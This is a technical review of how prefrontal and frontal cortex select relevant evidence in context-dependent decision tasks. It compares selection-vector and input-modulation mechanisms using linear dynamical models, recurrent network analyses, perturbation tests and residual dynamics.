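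The earlier two-unit examples of direct and indirect input modulation suggest why averages hide the difference between the mechanisms. Averaging over trials roughly replaces random pulses with steady evidence at some rate $c$. After $t$ time constants, relevant evidence has moved the state along the choice axis by $c(2t - 1 + e^{-t})$ in both examples. Irrelevant evidence has moved it by $c(1 - e^{-t})$ in the indirect case and by $-c(1 - e^{-t})$ in the direct case. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the rats' 1.3-second stimulus lasts 13 time constants, so by its end the relevant evidence has contributed $25c$ and the irrelevant evidence $c$ or $-c$. The mechanisms differ by a small offset that stops growing early in the trial, while the total displacement keeps growing.

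These paths were only qualitatively similar, however. Fitting models to the responses of hundreds of individual neurons might still favour one mechanism over the other.

### Two linear models of the monkey recordings

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues made that quantitative comparison with the 2013 recordings. They posted the result in February 2023 and published it in December 2024. Their models are linear dynamical systems that advance in steps of 50 milliseconds:

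$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B_m\,u^m_t + B_c\,u^c_t,\qquad y_t = C\,x_t + d.$$

The vector $y_t$ contains the averaged firing rates of all the recorded units, and $x_t$ is a latent state with far fewer dimensions. The matrix $A$ describes the recurrent dynamics. $B_m$ and $B_c$ set the directions in which the motion and colour inputs $u^m$ and $u^c$ push the state, and $C$ and $d$ convert the state into firing rates. Because time is discrete, the magnitude of a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $|\lambda|$ at each step, and a mode with an eigenvalue of 1 does not decay.

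In one class of models, $A$ could differ between contexts but the inputs could not. In the other, $A$ was fixed and the input matrices could change in both direction and strength. Every model also had a separate starting state for each context, which let it reproduce the separation between the two sets of paths along the context axis. In a linear model, a different starting state cannot change which input the system integrates.

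The researchers inferred the inputs from the recordings. An unrestricted input could produce any path by itself and leave nothing for the dynamics to explain, so they required a given motion strength to produce the same $u^m$ whatever the colour, and likewise for colour. The inputs for all strengths favouring the same side shared one time course, scaled up or down. The researchers also penalised large inputs, to encourage the models to generate the running total through $A$.

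The data were averages over correct trials for each of the 36 combinations of motion and colour in each context, from 727 units in monkey A and 574 in monkey F. For monkey A there are 785,160 data points, compared with 14,605 parameters in the best changed-input model and 13,215 in the best changed-dynamics model. Nearly nine tenths of these parameters are in $C$. The matrices that distinguish the mechanisms, $A$ and $B$, together have only about 540 entries in the changed-input model and 610 in the changed-dynamics model.

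To choose the number of dimensions and compare the models, the researchers left out one combination of motion and colour at a time, fitted the model to the other 35, and predicted the one left out. If strong leftward motion with weak red is left out, for example, the model can still learn the motion input from five other combinations and the colour input from another five. This tests whether a model can correctly combine familiar inputs in a new pair.

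The two classes of model predicted the left-out responses about equally well. Letting both the dynamics and the inputs change with context did not improve the predictions. A model in which only the starting state could change did much worse, so the test could reject a model that cannot select the relevant input.

The fits needed between 13 and 18 latent dimensions, far more than the four task variables of motion, colour, context and choice. Both classes did best with three-dimensional inputs for each stream and clearly worse with one-dimensional inputs. Most of the input lay in a plane, with one direction for the signed strength of the evidence and another for its strength regardless of sign. The input therefore followed a curve instead of a straight line as the evidence went from strongly favouring one target to strongly favouring the other.

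For monkey A, fitting each model 100 times from random starting values gave these averages:

| | Changed dynamics | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 16 | 18 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.96 (motion context), 0.99 (colour context) | 0.98 |
| Modes with time constants above 224 ms | 35% (motion context), 41% (colour context) | 55% |
| Irrelevant motion input | Same as relevant, by design | 38% weaker |
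| Irrelevant colour input | Same as relevant, by design | 22% weaker |
| Non-normality of the dynamics | Strong | Weaker |

### Why modest changes in the inputs are enough

A 38% reduction alone would not stop an input from influencing the choice. The inputs also changed direction between contexts, by about 33° for motion and 25° for colour along the dimensions that carry the sign of the evidence. These changes in direction were smaller than expected by chance, but together with the changes in strength they accounted for all the selection in the changed-input models.

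A small rotation can have a large effect if most of the input has no influence on the total. If we add a third unit that responds to the evidence but drives nothing to the two-unit network with selection vector $(1, 1)$, the selection vector becomes $(1, 1, 0)$. If the relevant input is then $(1, 1, 5)$ and the irrelevant one is $(1, -1, 5)$, they have the same length and are only 22° apart, but the first moves the total by 2 and the second by 0. A plot dominated by the third unit would show almost identical arcs in the two contexts.

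Both the changed-input models and the changed-dynamics models reproduced the 2013 plots, including arcs that looked stable across contexts. Mante and colleagues were right that the recordings contain strong irrelevant signals, but those signals don't show that the inputs stay the same in the directions that matter for the choice.

The source of such a change in the inputs is less clear. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that reductions of 22 to 38% are within the range of some attentional effects in sensory areas, although other studies report weaker or stronger effects. However, monkey A's middle temporal area showed no consistent effect of context. A change in direction could arise if context separately modulated several areas or groups of cells that supply the input. It could also arise from nonlinear responses within prefrontal cortex, so a good fit with changed inputs is not evidence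 that selection happens before the sensory signals arrive there.

### What the fits share with the 2013 mechanism

In both classes, selection depends on how the inputs align with the left eigenvectors of the dynamics. The changed-dynamics models rotate the left eigenvectors towards the relevant input, as the 2013 network did, while the changed-input models rotate the inputs towards fixed left eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue was close to 1 in every case, and the values in the table correspond to time constants of 1.2 to 5 seconds, longer than the 750-millisecond dot stimulus. The irrelevant inputs had almost no component along the left eigenvector of this slowest mode.

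The rest of the dynamics looked less like the 2013 network, which had a single slow mode. In the fits to monkey A, a third to a half of all modes had time constants above 224 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with a single line attractor.

The relevant evidence also entered mainly through faster modes rather than the slowest one. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues measured the load on each mode, which is the product of its left eigenvector and the input, and found the largest loads on modes with eigenvalues of 0.7 to 0.8 and time constants of 140 to 224 milliseconds. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.75 keeps only about 6% of its activity after ten steps, or half a second, so it can't store evidence from the start of the trial until the end.

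The choice signal developed in two phases. About 350 milliseconds into the trial, it lay mainly along these faster modes, which also rotated at more than one cycle per second. By the end of the trial, it lay along modes with time constants above 475 milliseconds and little or no rotation. The late direction was within 18° of the 2013 choice axis on average. The early direction also differed from the motion and colour axes, because activity along it followed only the relevant evidence.

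Aoi and colleagues had also found that choice information moves between dimensions, but they concluded that the recurrent dynamics rotate strongly late in the trial. In the linear fits, rotation mostly shapes the early choice signal. Both analyses show that one fixed choice axis misses part of the signal, but they differ on the dynamics that produce it, so inferring a mechanism directly from the shape of the neural activity's path is risky.

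Some of the extra slow modes may have little to do with evidence. A separate group of modes, with time constants of roughly 224 to 475 milliseconds, accounted for changes in activity that were the same in all conditions and seemed to track the passage of time. The number of slow modes therefore cannot be taken as the number of dimensions that store the decision.

The results for monkey F support the same general mechanisms for motion, but less clearly. Its activity showed strong integration of motion even when colour was relevant, and the two phases were less distinct or missing. The evidence for departures from the 2013 account therefore comes mainly from the other monkey.

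### Fitting a network whose mechanism is known

A linear model could produce extra slow modes or apparent phases simply because it approximates a nonlinear system. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues checked for this by applying the whole analysis to the averaged responses of 100 units from an RNN trained the same way as the 2013 network.

The fits to the RNN had mostly one-dimensional inputs and no separate phases of integration. Only 20 to 22% of their modes were slow, compared with 35 to 55% for monkey A. They still had more than one slow mode because the RNN's line of fixed points is curved and doesn't fit along a single straight direction. The extra complexity in the monkey data is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of using linear models, at least if the cortex otherwise resembles this kind of RNN.

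The check did not identify the RNN's mechanism. The RNN has fixed input weights, like the 2013 network, yet the changed-input models fitted its responses as well as the changed-dynamics models did. Evidently, the two descriptions can fit equally well even when one of them doesn't match how the network was built.

The changed-input fits to the RNN used a very large number of latent dimensions and extreme non-normal amplification, as if the parameters needed fine-tuning to imitate the wrong mechanism. The fits to the monkey recordings showed no such signs in either class of model. This may be mild evidence that changed inputs are a natural description of the cortex, but I would not put much weight on it, because the recordings are noisy and a model may need less fine-tuning to match a noisy target.

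### What an equal fit can and cannot show

The ambiguity has a simple source. Averaged recordings reveal the path $x_t$, but neither the dynamics nor the inputs that produced it. For any path and any matrix $A'$, the input

$$v_t = x_t - A'\,x_{t-1}$$

reproduces the path exactly. Suppose a total stays at 1 from step to step. A perfect integrator needs no input to hold it there, while a leaky one with an eigenvalue of 0.8 needs an input of 0.2 at every step. The fits show a milder version of this trade. The recurrent dynamics of the changed-input models held on to relevant evidence less well, and their inferred inputs were stronger and longer-lasting.

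Sharing inputs across conditions and penalising large ones rules out most, but not all, of these substitutions, so these averages, analysed with these models, don't favour either mechanism. This doesn't mean that the two are equally probable, or that the monkeys used a mixture. The fits are still evidence against early gating, since even the changed-input models kept most of the irrelevant signal.

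Using only correct trials adds a further ambiguity, because a choice signal arriving from another brain area would look like part of the relevant input. This could exaggerate the difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs. The 38% and 22% figures are best read as what the changed-input model requires, not as measurements of what reaches prefrontal cortex.

The models explained only 27% of the variance in monkey A's responses, but much of the remainder is probably noise, because the researchers neither smoothed the averages nor excluded units that fired weakly. A unit firing 20 spikes per second produces one spike per 50-millisecond window on average. If its spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, an average over 28 trials has a standard error of 3.8 spikes per second. If the unit's true rate had a standard deviation of 3 spikes per second, even a perfect model would explain only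 about 39% of the variance. The 66% that Valente and colleagues reported for their rank-one networks isn't comparable, because they denoised the averages first.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also compared their linear models with a more flexible one, tensor factor regression. In a linear dynamical system, the effect of an input $k$ steps later is $A^kB$. The flexible model can assign a separate effect to every pair of input and response times, so it can approximate some nonlinear dynamics. It predicted the left-out responses little or no better than the linear models, which suggests that linear dynamics within each context describe the averages well. But the flexible model still adds the effects of motion and colour, so neither it nor the linear models could capture an interaction between them. Noise could also hide a small difference between the two mechanisms.

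A linear model can even fit the data well and still imply the wrong memory mechanism. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two networks that integrate an input. One had a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, which holds a signal for a while by passing it from one activity pattern to the next. They fitted linear dynamical systems with five latent dimensions to 5% of the neurons in each network. Both fits were excellent, and both had a single very slow mode, although the chain itself has no slow mode. Five dimensions are too few to contain a long chain, so the fitted model can produce a long memory only through a large eigenvalue.

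Qian and colleagues analyzed simpler, noise-driven networks and found that this error does not arise when the connections are symmetric but can arise when the dynamics are non-normal. Selection through the selection vector requires non-normal dynamics. The monkey recordings also presumably cover far less than 5% of the relevant neurons. The eigenvalues near 1 in the fits are therefore only weak evidence for a line attractor.

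Single-trial recordings could remove some of the ambiguity. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* proves that, for a broad class of systems driven only by Gaussian noise, the full distribution of paths determines the dynamics up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If the map is the same in both contexts, it doesn't affect the split between selection vector and input modulation. The proof requires the moment-to-moment variability of activity around its average, and it assumes there is no unknown input. The 2013 pseudo-populations meet neither condition, because they lack the units' shared variability and the inputs to prefrontal cortex are unknown.

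## Measurements that could separate the mechanisms

The selection vector depends on how neural activity would evolve from states near its average path. Pulses of evidence, artificial stimulation and the brain's own variability all move activity off that path, and researchers have proposed tests based on each. None of these tests appears to have conclusively distinguished the mechanisms in an animal doing a context-dependent task.

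### Why the selection vector needs an extra dimension

A rank-one network described in firing rates can't change the direction of its selection vector. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, by Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), explains what a network needs to do so and derives a signature to look for in recordings.

One analysis treats the network as a small graph. Each stream of evidence is a node, the running total is another, and the strength of the arrow between two nodes depends on the network's connections and gains. In a rank-one network, the only route from the evidence to the total is direct, so context can produce only input modulation.

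Adding a dimension to the connection matrix can add an intermediate node, and with it a route from the evidence to the total by way of that node. Suppose the matrix is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\left(m\,n^{T} + m'\,n'^{T}\right).$$

The first term sustains the total. In the second, the weights $n'$ pick up the evidence and pass it on as the activity pattern $m'$, which $n$ then reads into the total. Let $D$ be the gain matrix, and write $\langle a, b\rangle$ for $a\cdot b/N$. If the intermediate node receives nothing but evidence, the selection vector points along

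$$n + \langle Dm', n\rangle\, n'.$$

The weights $n$ and $n'$ are fixed, but the coefficient $\langle Dm', n\rangle$, which sets how strongly the intermediate node affects the total, depends on the gains of the units that carry $m'$. When context changes those gains, the selection vector rotates within the plane spanned by $n$ and $n'$.

Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network that selects purely through its selection vector and has one intermediate node for each stream. If time advances in steps of one time constant, a pulse reaches its intermediate node at the second step in both contexts. At the third step, relevant evidence reaches the total and irrelevant evidence disappears. In a rank-one network, evidence enters the total at the second step or not at all.

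A trained network can have many intermediate nodes that feed one another. Only the arrows that leave the evidence can produce input modulation, while a change in any later arrow produces selection vector modulation. Networks with higher-dimensional connections should therefore tend to rely more on the selection vector. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the connection matrix as

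$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along different directions. Singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, give a dimension of 1.5. In trained networks of 128 units, the rank correlation between this number and the share of selection vector modulation was 0.92. Measuring it in an animal would require a map of the connections, so they also looked for a trace of the extra dimensions in the activity.

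### A response that rises and then fades

After a pulse, the evidence node decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time constant of a unit. An intermediate node that receives this signal with strength $b$ follows

$$b\,\frac{t}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

It starts at zero, peaks after one time constant and fades. In a chain of intermediate nodes, the second node peaks after two time constants, the third after three, and so on.

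No unit in a linearised rank-one network can respond like this. Its response to a pulse mixes the decaying evidence with the growing total:

$$\alpha\,e^{-t/\tau} + \beta\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

This changes monotonically from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so a unit whose response peaks some time after the pulse and then fades must reflect at least one more dimension. Zhang and colleagues found mainly monotonic profiles in a trained network with low-dimensional connections. Some units also had the peaked profile in a trained network with high-dimensional connections.

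The proposed population index uses every unit's response to a pulse in both contexts, estimated with the same kind of regression as in the rat study. Singular value decomposition then gives the few time courses that best account for all the responses. The leading time course persists and corresponds to the total, and the others are transient. The index is the share of the transient variance that remains after removing the largest transient time course. The index was close to zero in the low-dimensional example, and across the trained networks its rank correlation with the share of selection vector modulation was 0.90. Networks with a different nonlinearity or different initial weights gave similar results.

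This requires fairly modest recordings. The evidence must come in brief pulses at known times, and the time resolution must be fine enough to detect a peak. The neurons don't have to be recorded simultaneously, because the responses are averages. Pagan and colleagues' rat data meet these conditions. Their slope index uses only movement along the choice axis, so it discards the activity in other dimensions that the new index depends on.

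In a brain, though, a peaked response can have other causes. Evidence passes through several stages before it reaches frontal cortex, and each stage delays and smooths it, so the input that frontal cortex receives may already rise and fall. The index would then wrongly count upstream processing as selection vector modulation.

Activity that plays no part in the task can also disrupt the index. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding a second population to each of 75 trained networks. The added units responded to the evidence but had no connection to the original units or the output, so the mechanism was unchanged. They think the index works in trained networks because nearly all the activity there serves the task, and they warn that it may fail on recordings from higher brain areas.

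### Identical activity from different mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues also constructed two networks that produce the same activity in every unit but select one input, motion, by different mechanisms. Both networks have an ungated intermediate node, which receives motion evidence in both contexts, and a gated one, which receives it only in the motion context. In network A, the gated node feeds the total with constant strength, which is input modulation. In network B, the ungated node feeds the total, but only in the motion context, which is selection vector modulation.

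In both networks, the two intermediate nodes are active and the total moves by the same amount at the same time, so even a perfect recording of the responses to evidence could not distinguish the networks. Pushing the activity directly would reveal the difference. If each arrow has strength 1 when open, a unit push along an intermediate node moves the total as follows.

| Push along | A, motion context | A, colour context | B, motion context | B, colour context |
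|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated node | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gated node | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of a push changes with context only in network B. The networks are artificial, but they show why an index based on averaged responses can't be conclusive.

### Pushing the population directly

Stimulation can separate the mechanisms. If it changes the firing rates by a pattern $p$, the lasting movement along the choice axis is $s\cdot p$, where $s$ is the selection vector. A given pattern has the same lasting effect in both contexts if context changes only the inputs, but some patterns have different effects if context turns the selection vector. Measuring the effects of $d$ independent patterns is enough to recover the part of $s$ that lies in the space they span.

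The experimenter has to define the perturbation by the immediate change in firing it causes, rather than by the strength of the light or current. Stimulation acts on a neuron before its nonlinearity, so a context cue that changes the neuron's gain also changes how many spikes the same stimulation produces. Comparing responses to equal stimulation across contexts could therefore make input modulation look like a change in the selection vector.

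Soldado-Magraner and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require finding the selection vector. The test relies on the strong non-normality of their fitted models with changed dynamics, which can make a brief push grow before it decays. They simulated a push 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, along each of the first 20 principal components of the activity in each context, and measured the size of the disturbance over the rest of the trial.

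Across the 100 fitted models in each class, pushes along several of the 20 components grew strongly in the models with changed dynamics but consistently decayed in those with changed inputs. Amplification was intermediate in models where both changed. The researchers give no minimum number of directions to test, but an experiment that tried only one or two could easily miss the effect, because pushes along only some components grow strongly.

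The size of the disturbance has to be measured across the whole population, because the average effects along the choice axis alone hardly differed between the classes. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also simulated an easier experiment, in which one stream of evidence briefly drops to zero strength. The disturbance was larger in the models with changed inputs, but the differences were subtle and might be hard to detect.

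Strong amplification would favour one class of fitted models over the other, but it wouldn't exclude input modulation in general. In a network with a line attractor, a push of length 1 has its largest lasting effect, $|s|$, when it is along the selection vector $s$. The two-unit network with $s = (1, 1)$ therefore amplifies such a push to 1.41, yet it can select entirely through its inputs, with the same dynamics in both contexts. Like selection vector modulation, indirect input modulation needs a selection vector that differs from the choice axis.

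Finding no amplification at all would be more informative. If no push in any direction grew, $|s|$ would be 1, so $s$ would equal $\rho$ and only direct input modulation could select the evidence. This is hard to establish in practice, because a selection vector 20° from the choice axis amplifies a push by at most 6% in the long run, yet relaxation can still move the total by up to 36% of the length of an input orthogonal to that axis. With large inputs, that could be enough for selection. Comparing the lasting effect of the same push in both contexts is therefore the more direct test, though it needs more precise stimulation.

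O'Shea and Duncker describe experiments that used light and electrical current to perturb activity in monkeys, but in motor cortex during reaching rather than in frontal cortex during decisions. They found that the dynamics responsible for the task occupied a different space from the one identified by principal component analysis or targeted dimensionality reduction. The task dynamics' space was oriented to be robust to strong non-normal amplification elsewhere in the circuit. If frontal cortex is similar, perturbations along principal components could grow without affecting the decision. The optical stimulation was also broad and unstructured, whereas the simulated test requires perturbations along chosen patterns.

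In mice, *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) gives amplification a larger role. It fits an RNN to recordings from frontal cortex and the motor thalamus, made while the mice did a task with a delayed response. Pushing the fitted network along the dimension that best encodes the choice had little effect. Pushes outside the dimensions that encode task variables reliably changed the choice because the network transiently amplified them. This amplification spanned about ten dimensions, and the network then settled into a discrete stable state. The result makes strong non-normality in frontal cortex more plausible, but the evidence comes from a fitted model, and the task didn't require the mice to switch between streams of evidence.

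### What variability between trials reveals

The brain also pushes itself, because its activity differs from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same. Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, use these differences to isolate the recurrent dynamics. Suppose the state on each trial follows

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + b_t + \text{noise},$$

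where the unknown input $b_t$ is the same on every trial of a given condition. Subtracting the average over those trials leaves the residual $\epsilon_t$, which follows

$$\epsilon_t = A\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

Because the input has dropped out, if an experimenter could estimate $A$ in each context, its left eigenvectors would give the selection vectors without assuming anything about the time course of the input. Estimating $A$ could also distinguish networks A and B if noise entered their intermediate nodes, because a chance fluctuation in the gated node would reach the total in network A but not in network B.

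Spike counts are noisy measurements of the state, and this biases a simple regression of $\epsilon_t$ on $\epsilon_{t-1}$. In one dimension, if half of the measured variance is independent measurement noise, a true coefficient of 0.9 appears as 0.45. Galgali and colleagues therefore predict each residual from earlier time bins, whose measurement noise is separate, and use the prediction in the regression. In simulations, this recovered the correct dynamics.

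They applied the method to prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that judged motion and answered with an eye movement, pooling 164 sessions from one animal and 80 from the other. The estimated dynamics were eight-dimensional and varied over the trial, but they were always stable, so disturbances eventually died out. Average activity rotated strongly around the time of the eye movement, but the residuals did not show matching recurrent dynamics, which suggests that inputs from other areas drove the rotation.

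Stability still leaves room for strong non-normality. As Christodoulou (2022) explains, eigenvalues describe stability and timescale, while transient amplification depends on how the eigenvectors are aligned. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, so every disturbance eventually decays, yet a push in the right direction grows by 40% in one step. The largest singular value of $A$ gives this maximum growth, and the residual method estimates singular values as well as eigenvalues. But these monkeys always judged motion. Even nearly normal dynamics in their task would not show how prefrontal cortex behaves when it has to ignore a competing stream.

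The input may also vary between trials. If its fluctuations last from one time bin to the next, they look like memory in the recorded area. Suppose the recorded area and the area that feeds it each keep half of their activity from one bin to the next. Regressing the recorded area's residuals on their previous values then gives an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, even without measurement noise. If the recorded area had no memory, the estimate would be the upstream area's value, 0.5. Galgali and colleagues show that residuals generally reflect the combined dynamics of both areas, so a selection vector estimated this way might turn because of a change outside prefrontal cortex.

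The pseudo-populations from 2013 can't be used to estimate residual dynamics. In the rats' task, the pulse times differ between trials, so an analysis would have to remove the responses to the pulses before treating the rest as noise. Mante notes in a seminar abstract that residual dynamics also predict the effects of small, arbitrary perturbations. An experiment that combined this analysis with stimulation could therefore compare the predicted effects with the measured ones.

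### Estimating the selection vector from simultaneous recordings

Pagan and colleagues suggest estimating the selection vector in each context by fitting models to large populations recorded at the same time. They mention two methods. LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) trains an RNN to reproduce the spikes on each trial, which gives a cleaner estimate of the path on that trial. FINDR (flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks) fits a low-dimensional equation,

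$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(z, u),$$

where $z$ is the state of the population and $u$ is the evidence.

The terms in the selection formula can be computed from an equation of this kind. $F(z, 0)$ describes how activity moves without evidence. The derivative of $F(z, 0)$ at a slow point gives $M$, and the left eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue near zero gives $s$. The difference $F(z, u) - F(z, 0)$ gives the effective input. Computing $s$ and the effective input in both contexts gives $\Delta s\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$ and $\bar{s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}$, the two terms that the rat study couldn't separate.

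When a model infers its own inputs, as LFADS can, changes in the inputs may substitute for changes in the dynamics, and vice versa, as happened in the linear models of the monkey data. Tying the inputs to known pulse times limits this substitution.

The number of fitted dimensions matters even more. In the earlier three-dimensional example, only the selection vector changes with context. In a model that kept only the choice axis, a motion pulse would move the total by 2 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context. A selection vector cannot change direction in one dimension, so this difference would appear entirely as direct input modulation. The dimensions that turn the selection vector may account for little of the total variance, so a model can fit the spikes well and still omit them.

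The existing rat recordings average only about 18 neurons per session, which is probably too few to estimate the selection vector. In a single session with 170 units and 875 trials for one choice, Galgali and colleagues could recover only four of the eight dimensions they found by pooling sessions. Estimating the selection vector will probably require recording hundreds of neurons at once, with many trials in both contexts.

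## Whether the network really has a line attractor

All the accounts so far assume that the network stores its running total along a line attractor, whether context changes the selection vector, the inputs or both. Pagan and colleagues say they started from this hypothesis and tested its consequences, rather than trying to demonstrate the line attractor itself. A real network could depart from an exact line attractor in several ways, some of which affect selection much less than others.

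### An exact line and two approximations to it

Take a point on the choice axis where the state may still drift slightly, at a velocity $F^*$, and where the slowest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is close to zero but not exactly zero. The selection vector $s$ now satisfies $s^{T}M = \lambda_0 s^{T}$, so multiplying the linearised dynamics by $s^{T}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot r) = s\cdot F^* + \lambda_0\,(s\cdot r) + s\cdot\mathbf{i}(t).$$

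On an exact line attractor, $F^*$ and $\lambda_0$ are zero everywhere, and a pulse shifts the total by $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ permanently.

In a chain of slow points, the total drifts slowly even without evidence. If some of the points are true fixed points, stable points and saddles normally alternate along the chain, and a pulse has a permanent effect only if it carries the state past a saddle. Suppose the stable points are one unit apart, with saddles halfway between. Starting from a stable point, a pulse that moves the state by 0.4 eventually has no effect, while one that moves it by 0.6 eventually counts as 1. But if this drift takes ten seconds, little of it happens during a 750-millisecond trial.

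In the remaining case, a slow curve leads to a single stable point. $\lambda_0$ is negative, and every total decays towards the same value. With a decay time of 2.5 seconds, the earliest evidence in a 750-millisecond trial loses $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or 26%, of its effect by the end. Evidence spread evenly over the trial loses 14% on average. For the rats' 1.3-second trials, the losses would be 41% and 22%.

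In all three cases, evidence enters the equation only through $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$. If this product is zero for the irrelevant stream, none of that stream is added to the total, even if the network stores the total poorly. An imperfect line therefore affects storage, but it affects selection only if the selection vector changes direction along the curve, or if other modes also last long enough to influence the choice.

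### A slow curve attached to a stable point

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, co-authored by Mante, argues that a slow curve of this kind underlies the apparent line attractor in a 100-unit network trained on the dots task. Its main objection to the usual account is that small changes to the dynamics can destroy a continuum of fixed points. Slow points are also loosely defined, since the researcher has to choose how slow a point must be to count.

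The proposed replacement is a spectral submanifold. In its one-dimensional form, this is a smooth curve through a fixed point, tangent to one of the eigenvectors there, and a state on the curve stays on it. A small example shows how such a curve can resemble a line attractor:

$$x' = -0.1x,\qquad y' = -y + x^2.$$

The only fixed point is the origin, and the slow eigenvector points along the $x$ axis. The $x$ axis isn't a path of the system, because the $x^2$ term pushes the state off it. The slow path is a parabola, $y = ax^2$. Along it, $y' = 2ax\,x' = -0.2ax^2$, while the second equation requires $y' = (1-a)x^2$, so $a = 1.25$. After three time units, a state that starts off the parabola has closed 95% of its vertical distance from it, but $x$ has shrunk by only 26%. The parabola therefore looks like a curve of resting states, although only the origin is at rest.

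For the 100-unit network, the researchers used the same idea with more terms. They found a fixed point, took the eigenvector of its slowest or only unstable mode, and let $\eta$ be the position along that direction. They then fitted polynomials to simulated paths to express the rest of the state in terms of $\eta$, and fitted one more polynomial for the speed along the curve:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + a_3\eta^3 + a_4\eta^4 + a_5\eta^5.$$

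This replaces a hundred equations with one. With the evidence input turned off, the network had a stable fixed point in the region where trials begin, and one eigenmode there decayed much more slowly than the rest. The slow points that earlier work had described as a line attractor lay along the slow curve through this stable point.

When the evidence was on, the researchers instead found two stable points, one for each choice, with an unstable point between them. As the relevant evidence changed from negative to positive, the network went through four saddle-node bifurcations, in which a stable and an unstable point either appear together or merge and vanish. All four occurred between evidence values of −0.015 and 0.020, a small part of the training range of −0.15 to 0.15. A one-dimensional slow curve persisted throughout, because the network's state returns to the curve faster than neighbouring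 states on the curve converge or separate.

The main advantage of the single reduced equation over a linear approximation is that it can predict a whole decision. It reproduced the network's path from near the unstable point to a choice with a normalised error of about 3%. In this equation, relevant evidence determines the choice by moving the unstable point along the curve, because the network reaches whichever stable point is on the same side of the unstable point as its starting state. Changing the irrelevant evidence had almost no effect on the reduced dynamics.

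The paper also reports that the input's projection onto the slow curve does not determine the choice. At one evidence value, 0.036, the projection pointed towards the wrong option. The paper uses this result to assess the three mechanisms of Pagan and colleagues, but it challenges them less than it may seem to. The method defines position by an orthogonal projection, so the projected input appears to measure $\rho\cdot\mathbf{i}$, whereas in the linear theory the lasting effect depends on $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$.

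Two features of the study limit what it shows about integration. The evidence was constant within each trial, so the network could choose correctly by moving to one side, without storing a graded total of fluctuating samples. Training also required a constant output before the evidence arrived. The paper notes that settling at a stable point is a simple way to achieve this, so the stable point may be partly a product of the training target. For a network that must add up fluctuating evidence, the decay time along the curve matters more than whether the curve ends at a stable point.

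### A grid of fixed points

*Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* (Cohen, Aoi and colleagues, 2020, preprint) describes an RNN trained to reproduce both monkeys' choices and the responses of their prefrontal neurons, with one model unit for each recorded neuron. The model included sensory noise, which limited its performance as it does an animal's. The fitted network kept both relevant and irrelevant information, and it had a grid of fixed points for different stimulus conditions instead of a one-dimensional line attractor.

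A leaky linear network would also have such a grid, if each fixed point belongs to a stimulus that stays on. Under a constant effective input, the state comes to rest where $Mr + \mathbf{i} = 0$, or

$$r^* = -M^{-1}\mathbf{i}.$$

Motion and colour contribute separately to $\mathbf{i}$, so six strengths of each give 36 resting points arranged in a grid. On an exact line attractor, $M$ has an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no inverse. The network then has no resting point while it receives relevant evidence, because the total keeps growing.

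The grid is therefore evidence against an exact line, but it is compatible with good integration over a short trial. With a decay time of 2.5 seconds, the total after 750 milliseconds would have moved only 26% of the way to its resting point, and it would still be 86% of a perfect integrator's total. Recordings of such short stimuli also can't show directly where the activity would have settled, so any estimate of a distant fixed point's position depends on the fitted model.

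### Accumulation followed by rotation

The monkeys' activity departed from a fixed line more visibly, because its signals rotated into new directions after the early part of the trial. Aoi and colleagues developed sequential principal component analysis to find when this happened. The method orders directions by when activity first moves along them instead of by how much variance they explain. The rotation became prominent roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared.

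To test for rotation, they measured how far the activity turned and compared this angle with those in artificial data that had the same averages and covariances but no further structure. The rotation exceeded this baseline for most variables, though monkey F's colour signal was less consistent. Decoding also levelled off at about the time of the change. Motion could be read out accurately after about 150 milliseconds and colour after about 200, and neither estimate improved much afterwards.

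Aoi and colleagues suggest that the rotation marks commitment to a decision or preparation of the eye movement. A state resting on a straight line attractor would not rotate by itself, so the later rotation requires additional recurrent modes or outside input.

But rotation and a line attractor can occur in the same network. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained RNNs on a version of the dots task with a delay between the context cue and the dots. The networks integrated the evidence along line attractors, and their population activity also rotated strongly. Pagan and colleagues likewise stress that a line attractor can coexist with other dynamics. In their rats, the activity that changed over time regardless of the choice was almost perpendicular to the choice axis, at 89.7°. That finding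 doesn't explain the rotation in the monkeys, because their choice signal itself rotated.

If the monkeys integrated for only about 300 milliseconds, there is also less reason to expect a line attractor. With a decay time of 2.5 seconds, 89% of the earliest evidence would remain after that period, and with a decay time of 500 milliseconds, 55% would still remain.

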